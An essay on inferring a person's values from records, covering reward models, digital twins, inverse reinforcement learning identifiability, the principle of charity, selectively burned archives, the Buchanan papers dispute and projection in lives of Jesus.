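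Those judgements are also limited evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The reward model learns whatever the raters responded to, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device". Most systems use one β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons in which a bias probably swayed the rater count for less, but this requires someone to decide first which judgements are biased.

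Raters may also say how much better one answer is. Lambert reports that developers usually discard this information and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Meta used it for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the improvements were diminishing. How strongly a person prefers one thing to another is a large part of what an interpreter of her values wants to know, though leaving it out may be fine for building a chatbot.

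An algorithm that learns from comparisons can mistake what people want as a means for what they want for its own sake. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, so people preferred clips that showed progress up the ladder. The algorithm assumed that they were judging only the rewards inside each clip. It therefore inferred that being at the top of the ladder was valuable in itself, and the trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

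The algorithm could not tell whether people valued the ladder for itself or only as a way to reach the key, the same distinction drawn for James Smithson's bequest. Van Roy and a colleague later proposed scoring each clip by the rewards inside it plus the value of the position where it ends. The algorithm can then learn rewards and position values separately, provided the comparisons are varied enough to distinguish them.

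Training on comparisons is now one stage among several. Lambert describes newer stages in which models are trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers also skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The comparisons still shape the finished model, but there is no separate set of scores to inspect.

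### Predicting the person directly

The newest way to use a person's record is to create a digital twin. A researcher gives a language model the person's writings or answers and asks it to respond to new questions as that person would. This method needs neither a reward function nor comparisons.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a typical set-up. Its data come from Twin-2K-500, which contains survey answers from more than two thousand people. For each person, the language model can draw on answers to 500 questions to predict the answers to 88 others. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt identifies a Google model as the twin of a specific human and includes that person's raw answers, with the instruction to "use it as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Other researchers train a model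 further on large collections of human answers, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes.

This approach suits documents because nobody has to list the possible values in advance, choose β, or turn a letter into a choice among options. A language model can also use details that would not fit into a table of choices, such as the furniture that Edgar Allan Poe lost when John Allan disinherited him.

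The researcher, however, gets a rule for predicting a person's probable answers to questions, without an explicit account of the person's values. The donor example shows the difference. After three public gifts, music and reputation are tied at 0.46, and the chance that she will pick the concert hall for a fourth public gift is about 0.85. Someone who only wants to predict public gifts doesn't need to know which she values, because both lead to the same forecast. For an anonymous gift, the chance is about 0.67, a weighted average of 0.88 if she values music and 0.5 if she doesn't. To improve on that forecast, an interpreter needs to know why she gave.

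A digital twin that predicted a person correctly in enough different situations, including anonymous ones, would plausibly have to reflect her values somehow. But testing this requires questions that separate the rival explanations, and even a long survey may contain few of them. A twin can also predict fairly well by relying on what people in general say, so *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error is not evidence that the twin represents the individual.

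Asking the twin to list the donor's values doesn't solve the problem either, since the list is one more predicted response. The list may also depend on the wording of the request. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind described asking a language model whether it would do something that only made people think they were happy if real happiness were hard to bring about. The model answered no when asked for an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no.

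Some researchers are trying to make the predictions easier to inspect. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* argues that the usual methods leave it unclear how a person's earlier answers affect a given prediction, and it presents a method that shows which answers count, in which contexts and in which direction. An interpreter using such a method might see that the donor's fondness for opening nights raised the predicted chance that she would fund a concert hall. The interpreter would still have to find out whether the donor went for the music or to meet the other donors.

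## Why the evidence alone does not settle the values

Suppose a man writes in his diary every morning that he will stop drinking, but drinks every evening. This record fits at least three ordinary explanations. He may value sobriety but have a weak will. He may value drinking and write the resolutions for show, perhaps because his wife reads the diary. Or he may value both, and want sobriety in the morning and drink at night.

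More documents would help an interpreter who has only one week of the diary. For example, a record that the man secretly asked his employer to pay his wages to his sister, so that he couldn't spend them on drink, would make it unlikely that he was writing for show. But some questions about values are unidentifiable, which means that no amount of the available kind of evidence can answer them. The interpreter can answer those only by adding an assumption that such evidence can't supply.

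Even a rational person's values can be partly unidentifiable. Suppose a second man counts tomorrow's pleasures and pains at 90% of today's, and is indifferent to spending an evening at the tavern. The evening may give him neither pleasure nor pain, or it may give him 900 points of pleasure and a hangover of 1,000 points the next morning, which he counts as 900. Both accounts predict the same choices, however many evenings the interpreter observes.

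*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that, for a given environment and discount rate, behaviour is consistent with a family of reward functions that differ by terms that cancel out in this way, "regardless of how rich the data is". Observing behaviour in a different environment can narrow the family. For example, if a chemist starts selling a hangover cure, only the second account predicts that the man will go to the tavern every night. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 result that combining evidence from several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity.

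### Any values can explain any conduct

People's mistakes create a worse problem, which new environments don't necessarily solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, including its skill and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. The drinker's weak will would belong to his planner, and a love of drink to his reward function. A pair fits him if p(R) = π, where π is his policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the interpreter knows π completely, which is far more than any diary could tell her.

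Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π for every R, including the one in question.

The interpreter can therefore credit the drinker with a passion for collecting stamps, and blame his planner for the fact that he never buys one. Three pairs of this degenerate kind fit anybody's behaviour perfectly:

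| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces his actual policy regardless of the rewards | 0 for everything | He values nothing, and would write and drink just the same if he did |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He values writing each resolution and breaking it, both for their own sake, and never makes a mistake |
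| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates writing and drinking, and always does what he hates most |

The same difficulty affects the three ordinary explanations, because the likelihood in the probability formula is really an average over planners:

P(record | values) = sum over planners of P(record | values, planner) × P(planner)

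Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interpreter starts out thinking the diarist is equally likely to value sobriety or drink. She also thinks that one in five people who value sobriety are weak-willed enough to produce this diary, and that one in twenty who value drink would keep up such a pretence. The odds are then four to one that he values sobriety. If she swaps the two proportions, the odds are four to one that he values drink. She can't determine from the diary which proportions are right, and studying other drinkers would help only if she already knew which of them valued sobriety.

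### Why simplicity does not exclude the strange pairs

When there are too many possible explanations, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the drinker's policy is a million bits long, and that a simple operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, takes about 100 bits. If a pair fits him, applying its planner to its reward function gives his policy. So no such pair can be much shorter than 999,900 bits, because it would then give a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent pair needs only the policy, an instruction to ignore the rewards, and a reward function of zero. Together these take perhaps 1,000,200 bits, which is close to the minimum. The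 greedy and anti-greedy pairs are almost as short, for the same reason.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. One explanation of the drinker's behavior is that he values sobriety but has a weak will. Another flips the sign of every number in his reward function, so that he wants to be drunk, and gives him a planner that flips the signs back before applying the same weak will. The two changes cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behavior, and the second is hardly any longer as a program.

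Part of this argument is only semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the basic operations are short, but they leave it to intuition how short they must be.

They also can't prove that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. This matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. If the sensible pair were shorter than its rivals by even a few hundred bits in a million, the prior would strongly favor it.

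Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to expect it to be longer. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also contain judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person from day to day. After thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer people's values from their behaviour. These are good reasons, though the last is weak evidence about what is possible.

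Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an interpreter could then use the indifferent pair for half the situations and the greedy pair for the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that "simplicity" is imprecise and that its relevance to decision making is obscure.

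### Slightly wrong models of a person

In practice, most interpreters avoid the theorem by choosing a planner in advance, as many IRL algorithms do with the Boltzmann model. They then risk misspecification, which means using a wrong model of how values produce behaviour or words.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an interpreter who wrongly assumes someone had an option may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. A biographer might take the drinker's resolutions less seriously because he never entered a clinic, even though the nearest one was 300 miles away.

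Long-term plans can mislead an interpreter even when she predicts behaviour well. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. One that models the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about the plan would bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm selected for accuracy may therefore have the wrong account of the person's values. The mistake becomes visible only if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the algorithm will predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

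Evans and two colleagues had earlier developed algorithms that infer a person's biases and preferences together. Steinhardt and Evans show why this can help by simulating a woman, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. The standard algorithm assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does the work, it attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started. A second algorithm allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, which leads people to keep postponing things they want done. This algorithm never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

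The second algorithm would also suit the drinker, who every evening puts off stopping until tomorrow. But it protects his resolutions only because its designers treated the extra weight he gives the present as a bias. Someone else could treat that weight as part of his values, and say that when evening comes he wants a drink more than he wants to be sober. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so observation alone cannot settle which is right. Choosing between them takes a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a person's value and what counts as their mistake.

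Better models of people may not solve much of the problem, because a small error in the model can still lead to a large error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite ones. If an algorithm is even slightly wrong about a person's discount rate or what their actions lead to, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

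Suppose the man who is indifferent to the tavern counts tomorrow at 91% of today and the tavern does nothing for him, but an algorithm assumes a rate of 90%. It may still infer that he gets 900 points of pleasure and a hangover of 1,000, because the two cancel out at 90%. At his real rate, that hangover would count as 910, so an evening at the tavern would leave him 10 points worse off. If his real preferences are worth only a point or two each, this imaginary aversion outweighs all of them. An algorithm that inferred 90,000 and 100,000 would fit his behaviour equally well, but its error would be 100 times larger.

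These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward small numbers would have given the tavern a value of zero. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one remains among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which bad models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Some mistakes do little harm even in theory. If the interpreter knows the whole policy, assuming the wrong β in the Boltzmann model doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks policies.

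*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve models of how people turn values into behaviour. Researchers can add psychological detail by hand, as Evans and his colleagues did, or have an algorithm learn the model from data. If the algorithm has to learn people's values from the same data at the same time, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what it can infer.

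### Acting without knowing someone's values

Some ambiguities don't affect what anyone should do. For instance, doubling every number in a reward function changes no decision. When an ambiguity does matter, an interpreter who has to act on someone's behalf can still limit the damage.

Suppose the drinker's sister finds a bottle in his room while he is out. She considers only two explanations, and estimates how much worse each action would be than the best one available:

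| Action | Loss if he values sobriety | Loss if he values drink | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bottle | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pour it away | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lock it up and tell him | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Lazzati and Metelli's rule is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, she should lock the bottle up, although that isn't the best action under either explanation. They also use the worst loss from the chosen action, here 3, to measure how uninformative the evidence is for this decision. If she can't accept a loss of 3, she needs to find out more about him before she acts.

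*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends a set of actions instead of a single one. The set is as large as possible while the loss stays within a chosen limit under every candidate model. With a limit of 6, the sister could pour the drink away or lock it up, and could choose between them for reasons unrelated to her theory of her brother.

Other researchers try to infer less than a full reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who learns from experience, so that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. It proves that in general an observer can find out which action is best for her, but not how much she values each of the others. That may be enough for recommending films, but a biographer also needs to know what a person would have given up for what. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for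 a reward function that roughly preserves how players respond to each other, and finds that watching one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even for this.

Economists have used inferred preferences to advise on untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a lower one would do. The study inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax and concluded that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would make most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The forecasts of revenue and emissions depend only on what people would do. The claim that most people would be better off also requires that their choices reflect what they value, which is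 much safer to assume about buying cars than about drinking alcohol.

All these methods need a limited list of candidate reward functions. If the drinker's sister had to allow for every reward function that fits his behaviour given some planner, the list would include one on which he wants her to burn the house down. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy she follows, some reward function on this list makes her loss at least half as large as the largest loss any policy could cause. Cautious decision rules therefore help only after someone has excluded the absurd candidates.

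### What excludes the absurd candidates

People constantly infer each other's values from behavior. No reader of the diary would conclude that the man hates both writing and drinking and always does what he hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and observe that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Because their theorem also applies to human interpreters, they infer that people must share normative assumptions.

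The assumptions that make interpretation possible can be wrong, and people only partly share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People probably agree most about absurd candidates like the anti-greedy pair and least about cases like the diary, which a temperance campaigner and a publican might read very differently.

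Ordinary psychology gives a better reason to exclude some planners. Addiction and impatience are common, so a weak will is a credible explanation. The anti-greedy planner can be excluded for practical purposes because no known person reliably works out the best action and then does the opposite. Still, psychologists often have to assume something about people's values before they can call a tendency a bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. That is a mistake only if they didn't want their spending to depend on those digits, an assumption that is obviously right but that the experiment didn't test.

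Evidence about how a person reaches decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call instead of fold. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because the chance is high, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls because the chance is low, she wants to flatter him. An interpreter would have to know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is hard even with a living brain to study. When the person is dead and left only a diary, the closest evidence of those steps may be a draft with crossings-out.

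More data about behaviour alone would not settle a case like the drinker's. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it correctly predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations. They also report a suggestion that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have thought carefully or taken advice. This would make the drinker's morning resolution better evidence of his values than his evening drink. But he writes the resolution every day, so writing it may be as much a habit as the drinking.

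### Davidson, Lewis and the principle of charity

Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before IRL existed. In his 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity: assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpretation required this assumption, because if someone's beliefs seemed mostly false and incoherent, the interpreter would have no reason to think she had identified his beliefs at all.

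Davidson's argument works well against two of the degenerate pairs. If a man always does what he supposedly hates most, his behaviour gives no reason to say he hates it. Under the indifferent pair, he has no reason for anything he does. The greedy pair is harder to exclude, because it makes the drinker perfectly rational. Few people value both making a resolution and breaking it as ends in themselves, but charity counts against the pair only if the interpreter also assumes that the drinker's values are recognisably human.

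Charity helps much less in choosing among the three ordinary explanations. Taking the drinker at his word suggests that he values sobriety but acts irrationally every evening. Treating his drinking as rational suggests that he values drink but is insincere every morning. If he values both, his words and actions are each partly reasonable, but ambivalence can fit almost any behaviour, including Kafka's instructions to burn his papers.

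In a 1974 essay, also called *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis divided the assumption into several principles for interpreting an imaginary man named Karl. One, a form of charity, is that Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have had if she had lived his life. Another is that his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Others connect what he believes with what he says.

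This is more useful to a biographer than Davidson's version, because she can investigate a life. She may discover that the drinker's father died of drink, or that he met all his friends at the tavern, and each discovery changes what it was reasonable for him to want. It also deals with the greedy pair, since hardly anyone who lived his life would have those values. But Lewis gave no formula for weighing his principles when they conflict, as they do over the diary. The interpreter also still supplies the standard. A teetotaller and a wine lover could both imagine the drinker's life in detail, apply Lewis's principles carefully, and disagree about what he valued.

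## Lost papers, selective quotation and forced consistency

Most interpreters have only the papers that somebody kept, and their readers have only the passages the interpreters chose to quote. Either kind of selection can give a false picture of the person's values, even when every document is genuine.

### Letters that somebody burned

The American novelist Constance Fenimore Woolson wrote dozens of letters to her friend Henry James, who destroyed them. Her biographer Anne Boyd Rioux writes in *Is the biographer necessarily a vulture?* that James burned letters in bonfires in his later years to keep biographers away. People have speculated ever since about what he and Woolson were hiding.

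James's bonfires are poor evidence that he had a secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of men with an affair to hide would burn their letters, and so would 90% of men with no affair who hated biographers as much as James did. The burning would then raise the odds of an affair by less than 6%. It would be much more suspicious if James had kept everyone's letters except Woolson's. With the letters gone, Rioux argues from Woolson's novels that she must have known love to write them. That may be right, but novelists also learn from other people's lives, and Rioux admits to speculating.

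Woolson burned papers too. Her brother, who was mentally ill, kept a diary in the days before he killed himself, and she destroyed it. In this case biographers know roughly what she wanted to hide, because she had written to her nephew about her worries. She marked those letters "burn", but once she had posted them she had to rely on him to do it, and some survived. Letters that recipients kept are therefore a useful check on the papers that a writer or her family left behind.

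Selective burning can have a large effect. Suppose a man writes 1,000 letters, and 300 of them express religious doubt. His heirs burn 80% of those and 10% of the rest, which leaves 60 letters that express doubt and 630 that don't. A biographer who reads every surviving letter will find doubt in 60 out of 690, or about 9%, when the true figure was 30%. She would get the same percentage if he had written 10,000 letters in the same proportions and his heirs had burned them at the same rates, so a larger archive doesn't reduce the error.

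If she knew what share of each kind of letter the heirs had burned, she could work backwards to the original 300 doubting letters and 700 others. Usually she has to guess. If she assumes that they burned half of the doubting letters and 10% of the rest, she will estimate that he expressed doubt in about 15% of his letters, which is half the true figure. A batch of letters that the heirs never held would help more. If an old friend kept all 50 letters he received, and 15 of them express doubt, she has good reason to suspect that the heirs burned doubting letters, though the man may also have confided in this friend more than in others.

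The Common Reader largely trusts John Stuart Mill's praise of his wife, partly because no surviving evidence disproves it. The same reasoning would fail for the man whose pious heirs burned most of the letters that could have disproved his reputation for faith.

Archives also preserve some people's papers much better than others'. Libraries have long collected the papers of statesmen, famous writers and rich families. A servant may appear only in an employer's will or account book, which makes the employer's opinion of her far easier to recover than her opinion of the employer. Woolson's niece published her aunt's stories, letters and journals so that the public would remember her, and presumably chose what to print with that aim in mind.

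### Sixty accurate quotations

Suppose 3,000 letters survive from a generous woman, and 60 of them (2%) are mean because she was ill or angry when she wrote them. A biographer who calls her a miser could quote a different mean letter on every fifth page of a 300-page book. Every quotation could be accurate, so a reader who checked the footnotes would find no errors. In a random sample of 60 letters, only about one would be mean.

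Even if the woman was generous, the biographer was almost certain to find 60 mean letters in an archive of 3,000, so by the probability formula the quotations hardly change the odds. The reader would learn far more from knowing that the other 2,940 letters are kind, but biographers rarely report such figures.

### The dispute over James Buchanan's papers

In 2017 the Duke University historian Nancy MacLean published *Democracy in Chains*, which relies heavily on the papers of the economist James Buchanan. Buchanan won the Nobel prize in 1986 for work on public choice, which uses economic models to explain how governments behave. MacLean argued that he founded public choice out of resentment at *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, and later gave the billionaire Charles Koch a strategy for restricting democracy.

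Many of MacLean's critics were libertarians who admired Buchanan. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Steven Teles did not share his politics, but in Boston Review they argued that the documents did not support her main claims. In one document, Buchanan asked the president of the University of Virginia for money for a new centre and praised a social order "built on individual liberty". MacLean read "individual liberty" as code, and thought he wanted to defend the white Southern way of life. Farrell and Teles objected that she had supplied the coded meaning herself. They also distrusted her use of letters to donors, since people asking for money tend to adapt what they write.

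Farrell and Teles proposed a different reading of the same evidence, in which Buchanan cared most about liberty as he understood it and was willing to exploit segregationists to promote it. That would explain why he supported privatizing Virginia's schools even though the effect on integration was obvious, and why he hired a South African economist who used public choice theory to attack apartheid. This reading is unflattering to Buchanan, but it attributes different values to him than MacLean does.

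MacLean noticed that Buchanan's later papers never mention Chile under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, where he had given lectures, and called this a "telling omission". Farrell and Teles suggested that Buchanan may not have thought he had any significant influence there. He might have kept quiet because he was ashamed of his role or because he had hardly played one, so his silence is very weak evidence for either account.

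The most damaging charge concerns a speech Koch gave in January 1997, when he pledged $10 million to a centre named after Buchanan. MacLean quoted him on "our superior technology" and took this to mean Buchanan's theory and strategy. Farrell and Teles, who credit the libertarian historian Brian Doherty with spotting the problem, say that Koch mentioned Buchanan only twice, in passing, and was praising market principles, particularly his own management philosophy. Anyone can check this against the full speech, which isn't possible with a claim about hidden meaning.

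MacLean answered in an interview, Perry's *Nancy MacLean Responds to Her Critics* (2017). She said that she and Farrell must have different ideas of adequate evidence, and that many of her critics had not disclosed grants from foundations linked to Koch. As evidence that Buchanan had advised the Chilean regime, she cited its leading newspaper and his letter of thanks to a senior official. These show that he gave advice, but not that anyone followed it. She had a better answer to an economist who found it "astonishing" that she compared Buchanan with John C. Calhoun, the pro-slavery senator. She pointed out that two of the economist's colleagues had called Calhoun's thought a precursor of public choice theory.

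She also said she was tracing the impact of ideas, not writing a biography. But explaining why Buchanan founded a centre still means making a claim about his values, even outside a biography.

Other historians defended her. Public Seminar's *The Controversy over Democracy in Chains* (2017) complained that the critics had not properly engaged with her core arguments. The Society for US Intellectual History's *This Week Roundtable on Democracy in Chains* (2017) objected to demands for a "smoking gun", because even explicit sources need interpretation. That is true of any archive, but Farrell and Teles had asked for evidence that favored her interpretation over the alternatives. Fleury and Marciano (2018), in *The Sound of Silence*, a long review in an economics journal, concluded that she read too much into some parts of Buchanan's life and overlooked others, including his attention to ethics.

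Farrell and Teles did not think MacLean was dishonest, and they accepted that she might turn out to be right, because many of Koch's internal documents are unavailable. Those missing documents could mislead even a careful historian. If one man's papers are open and another's are closed, the first will tend to look more important than he was.

### Law-office history

Lawyers are supposed to pick the evidence that helps their client, but judges are not. In *Clio and the Court* (1965), the constitutional historian Alfred Kelly accused the US Supreme Court of "law-office history", meaning choosing historical facts that favor a conclusion and disregarding those that don't. Kelly himself had helped the lawyers in *Brown* prepare their historical argument against segregation, and later admitted that they had quietly ignored some of the facts.

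Critics made the same accusation after *District of Columbia v. Heller* in 2008. Both the majority and the main dissent used old documents to argue at length about what the Second Amendment meant. The majority concluded that it protects a person's right to keep a gun at home for self-defence, while the dissent concluded that it protects only a right connected with service in a militia.

Judges can reply that they have to decide the case on whatever history they have, and that each side's lawyers had the chance to correct the other's account. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but the history is still incomplete. If each side quotes 60 different documents from a collection of 3,000, a reader doesn't know what is in the other 2,880.

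### Making a person consistent

Even an interpreter who isn't arguing for a side may neglect some of the evidence because she expects a person to be consistent. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, called this expectation the "mythology of coherence". In his example, historians knew that the philosopher John Locke had defended a markedly authoritarian position in his earliest political works, but still called him a liberal. Skinner wrote that on their approach "Locke at thirty is evidently not yet 'Locke'". He objected that the liberal views were at best those Locke held in his fifties, and that Locke would have rejected them in his thirties.

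An interpreter can make a person look consistent by ignoring the documents that don't fit, as these historians did. She can also invent a theory complicated enough to explain every document, but this leads to overfitting, where the theory matches the existing evidence so closely that it fails on new evidence.

Suppose a merchant gives money to his church in eight years out of ten. One biographer says that he valued the church and usually gave. Another notices that he gave nothing in 1811 and 1816, finds that both years followed a quarrel with a cousin, and concludes that he valued the church but put family honour first. The second account fits all ten years, while the first, if it predicts a gift every year, fits only eight. But suppose the two gaps were accidents, and he has an 80% chance of giving in any year. Over the next ten years, the first account will be right about 80% of the time.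 If he quarrels with his cousin twice more, the second account will be right in about 20% of the two years that follow a quarrel and 80% of the other eight, or 68% overall. It fits the record better but predicts less well because it treats two accidents as evidence of what he valued.

Skinner thought that historians have no reason to expect a writer's works to form one system, because writers pursue different aims in different books, often over several decades. He used this argument against F. C. Hood's account of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes based obedience to government on self-interest, but he also wrote about religion in later works. Hood combined the two and concluded that Hobbes had a double theory, in which just people obey because God commands it and unjust people obey because it serves their interests. Skinner replied that *Leviathan* had its own purpose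 and that historians should not interpret it through the later books.

Bevir (1997), in *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, replies that this is right about a writer's purposes but not about their beliefs. A historian who wants to know what Hobbes believed has to ask how Hobbes's views on self-interest and God fitted together, even if Hood got the answer wrong.

Like Donald Davidson with his principle of charity, Bevir argues that interpretation can't begin without presuming some consistency. Saying that a shop is open means something only because it rules out the shop being closed. Action requires some consistency too, because nobody can book a skiing holiday, pack skis and catch the right bus without beliefs that fit together and stay fairly stable. For Bevir, consistency is a starting presumption, which interpreters should give up when the evidence goes against it. He accepts that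 in actual historical work his disagreement with Skinner is a matter of degree.

Bevir's argument is convincing about beliefs but supports much less about values. Bevir points out that a person can rationally want to eat chocolate for its taste and also want not to eat it for the sake of his teeth. However, he can't rationally believe both that he is eating it and that he isn't. Each time he is offered some, he has to rank one desire above the other, but he may rank them differently tomorrow. An interpreter can therefore reasonably presume that Locke's beliefs in any given year were roughly consistent, but has much less reason to presume that he always made the same trade-off between liberty and order.

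### Finding oneself in the record

An interpreter may fill gaps in a record with her own values, which psychologists call projection. In *The Quest of the Historical Jesus* (1906), the theologian Albert Schweitzer described more than a century of examples. Rationalist theologians had portrayed Jesus as an admirable teacher of virtue and reason. Karl Bahrdt and Karl Venturini, who wrote when the Illuminati, a secret society, had made a great impression, portrayed him as the tool of a secret order. Schweitzer concluded that each epoch found its own thoughts in Jesus and that each author created him "in accordance with his own character".

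George Tyrrell, a Catholic priest, made the point more memorably in *Christianity at the Cross-Roads*, published in 1909 after his death. He compared the Protestant historian Adolf von Harnack to someone who looks down a deep well and sees his own Liberal Protestant face at the bottom. Tyrrell was hardly neutral either. The Spectator's review of the book mentions the Papacy's uncompromising attitude to him and a controversy that broke out over his open grave.

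Schweitzer blamed the sources as well as the biographers. The first three Gospels are collections of loosely connected anecdotes that give almost no hint of how Jesus thought of himself, so a biographer has to supply the motives. But a portrait isn't wrong just because it resembles its author or serves his purposes. Schweitzer thought the greatest lives of Jesus were those Hermann Reimarus and David Strauss wrote "with hate", and that their hostility to the supernatural sharpened their historical insight. He judged a hypothesis by whether it was compatible with the recorded facts as a whole.

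The psychologist Nicholas Epley and four colleagues studied projection experimentally in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009). In the first four of seven studies, they surveyed Boston rail commuters, students and a nationally representative group of Americans, which had 1,000 people according to *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong, 2009). Participants gave their own views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, then estimated, in random order, the views of God, an average American, and public figures such as Bill Gates and George W. Bush. Their own views consistently matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of anyone else's.

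This correlation could mean that people had taken their own views from what they believed God's to be. Epley's team therefore changed people's own views and checked whether their estimates of God's views changed too. About 145 volunteers read either a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, or the reverse. Those who read the stronger case in favor became more supportive, and also more likely to think that God supported it. In another study, 59 people wrote a speech about the death penalty and delivered it, according to the University of Chicago's *Study*, in front of a video camera. The speech shifted their own views and their estimates of God's views together. Across these two studies, the researchers found no such consistent effect on estimates of other people's views.

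In the seventh study, 17 people answered similar questions in a brain scanner. A region linked to thinking about oneself was about as active when they considered God's views as when they considered their own, and less active when they considered an average American's. This fits the other results but adds little support, because the region could be active during several kinds of reasoning. The participants were also nearly all American Christians.

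David Killoren, quoted on the blog Razib, offers another explanation. Most believers think God is always right about morality, so if an argument convinces them that affirmative action is right, they should conclude that God supports it. This is sound reasoning from their premises, not a failure to distinguish God's mind from their own. It is a serious objection to calling the results a bias, but it doesn't remove the problem for biographers. A biographer who regards her subject as exceptionally wise can reason the same way and revise the opinions she attributes to him whenever she revises her own.

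Believers can at least consult a record of Jesus's teachings. Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, asked American Christians to place themselves and a present-day Jesus on a political scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). On average, liberals put themselves at 21 and Jesus at 27, while conservatives put themselves at 77 and Jesus at 73. The two versions of Jesus were 46 points apart, about four-fifths of the gap between the groups' own positions. A survey like this can't show how far people had adapted their view of Jesus to their politics, rather than the reverse.

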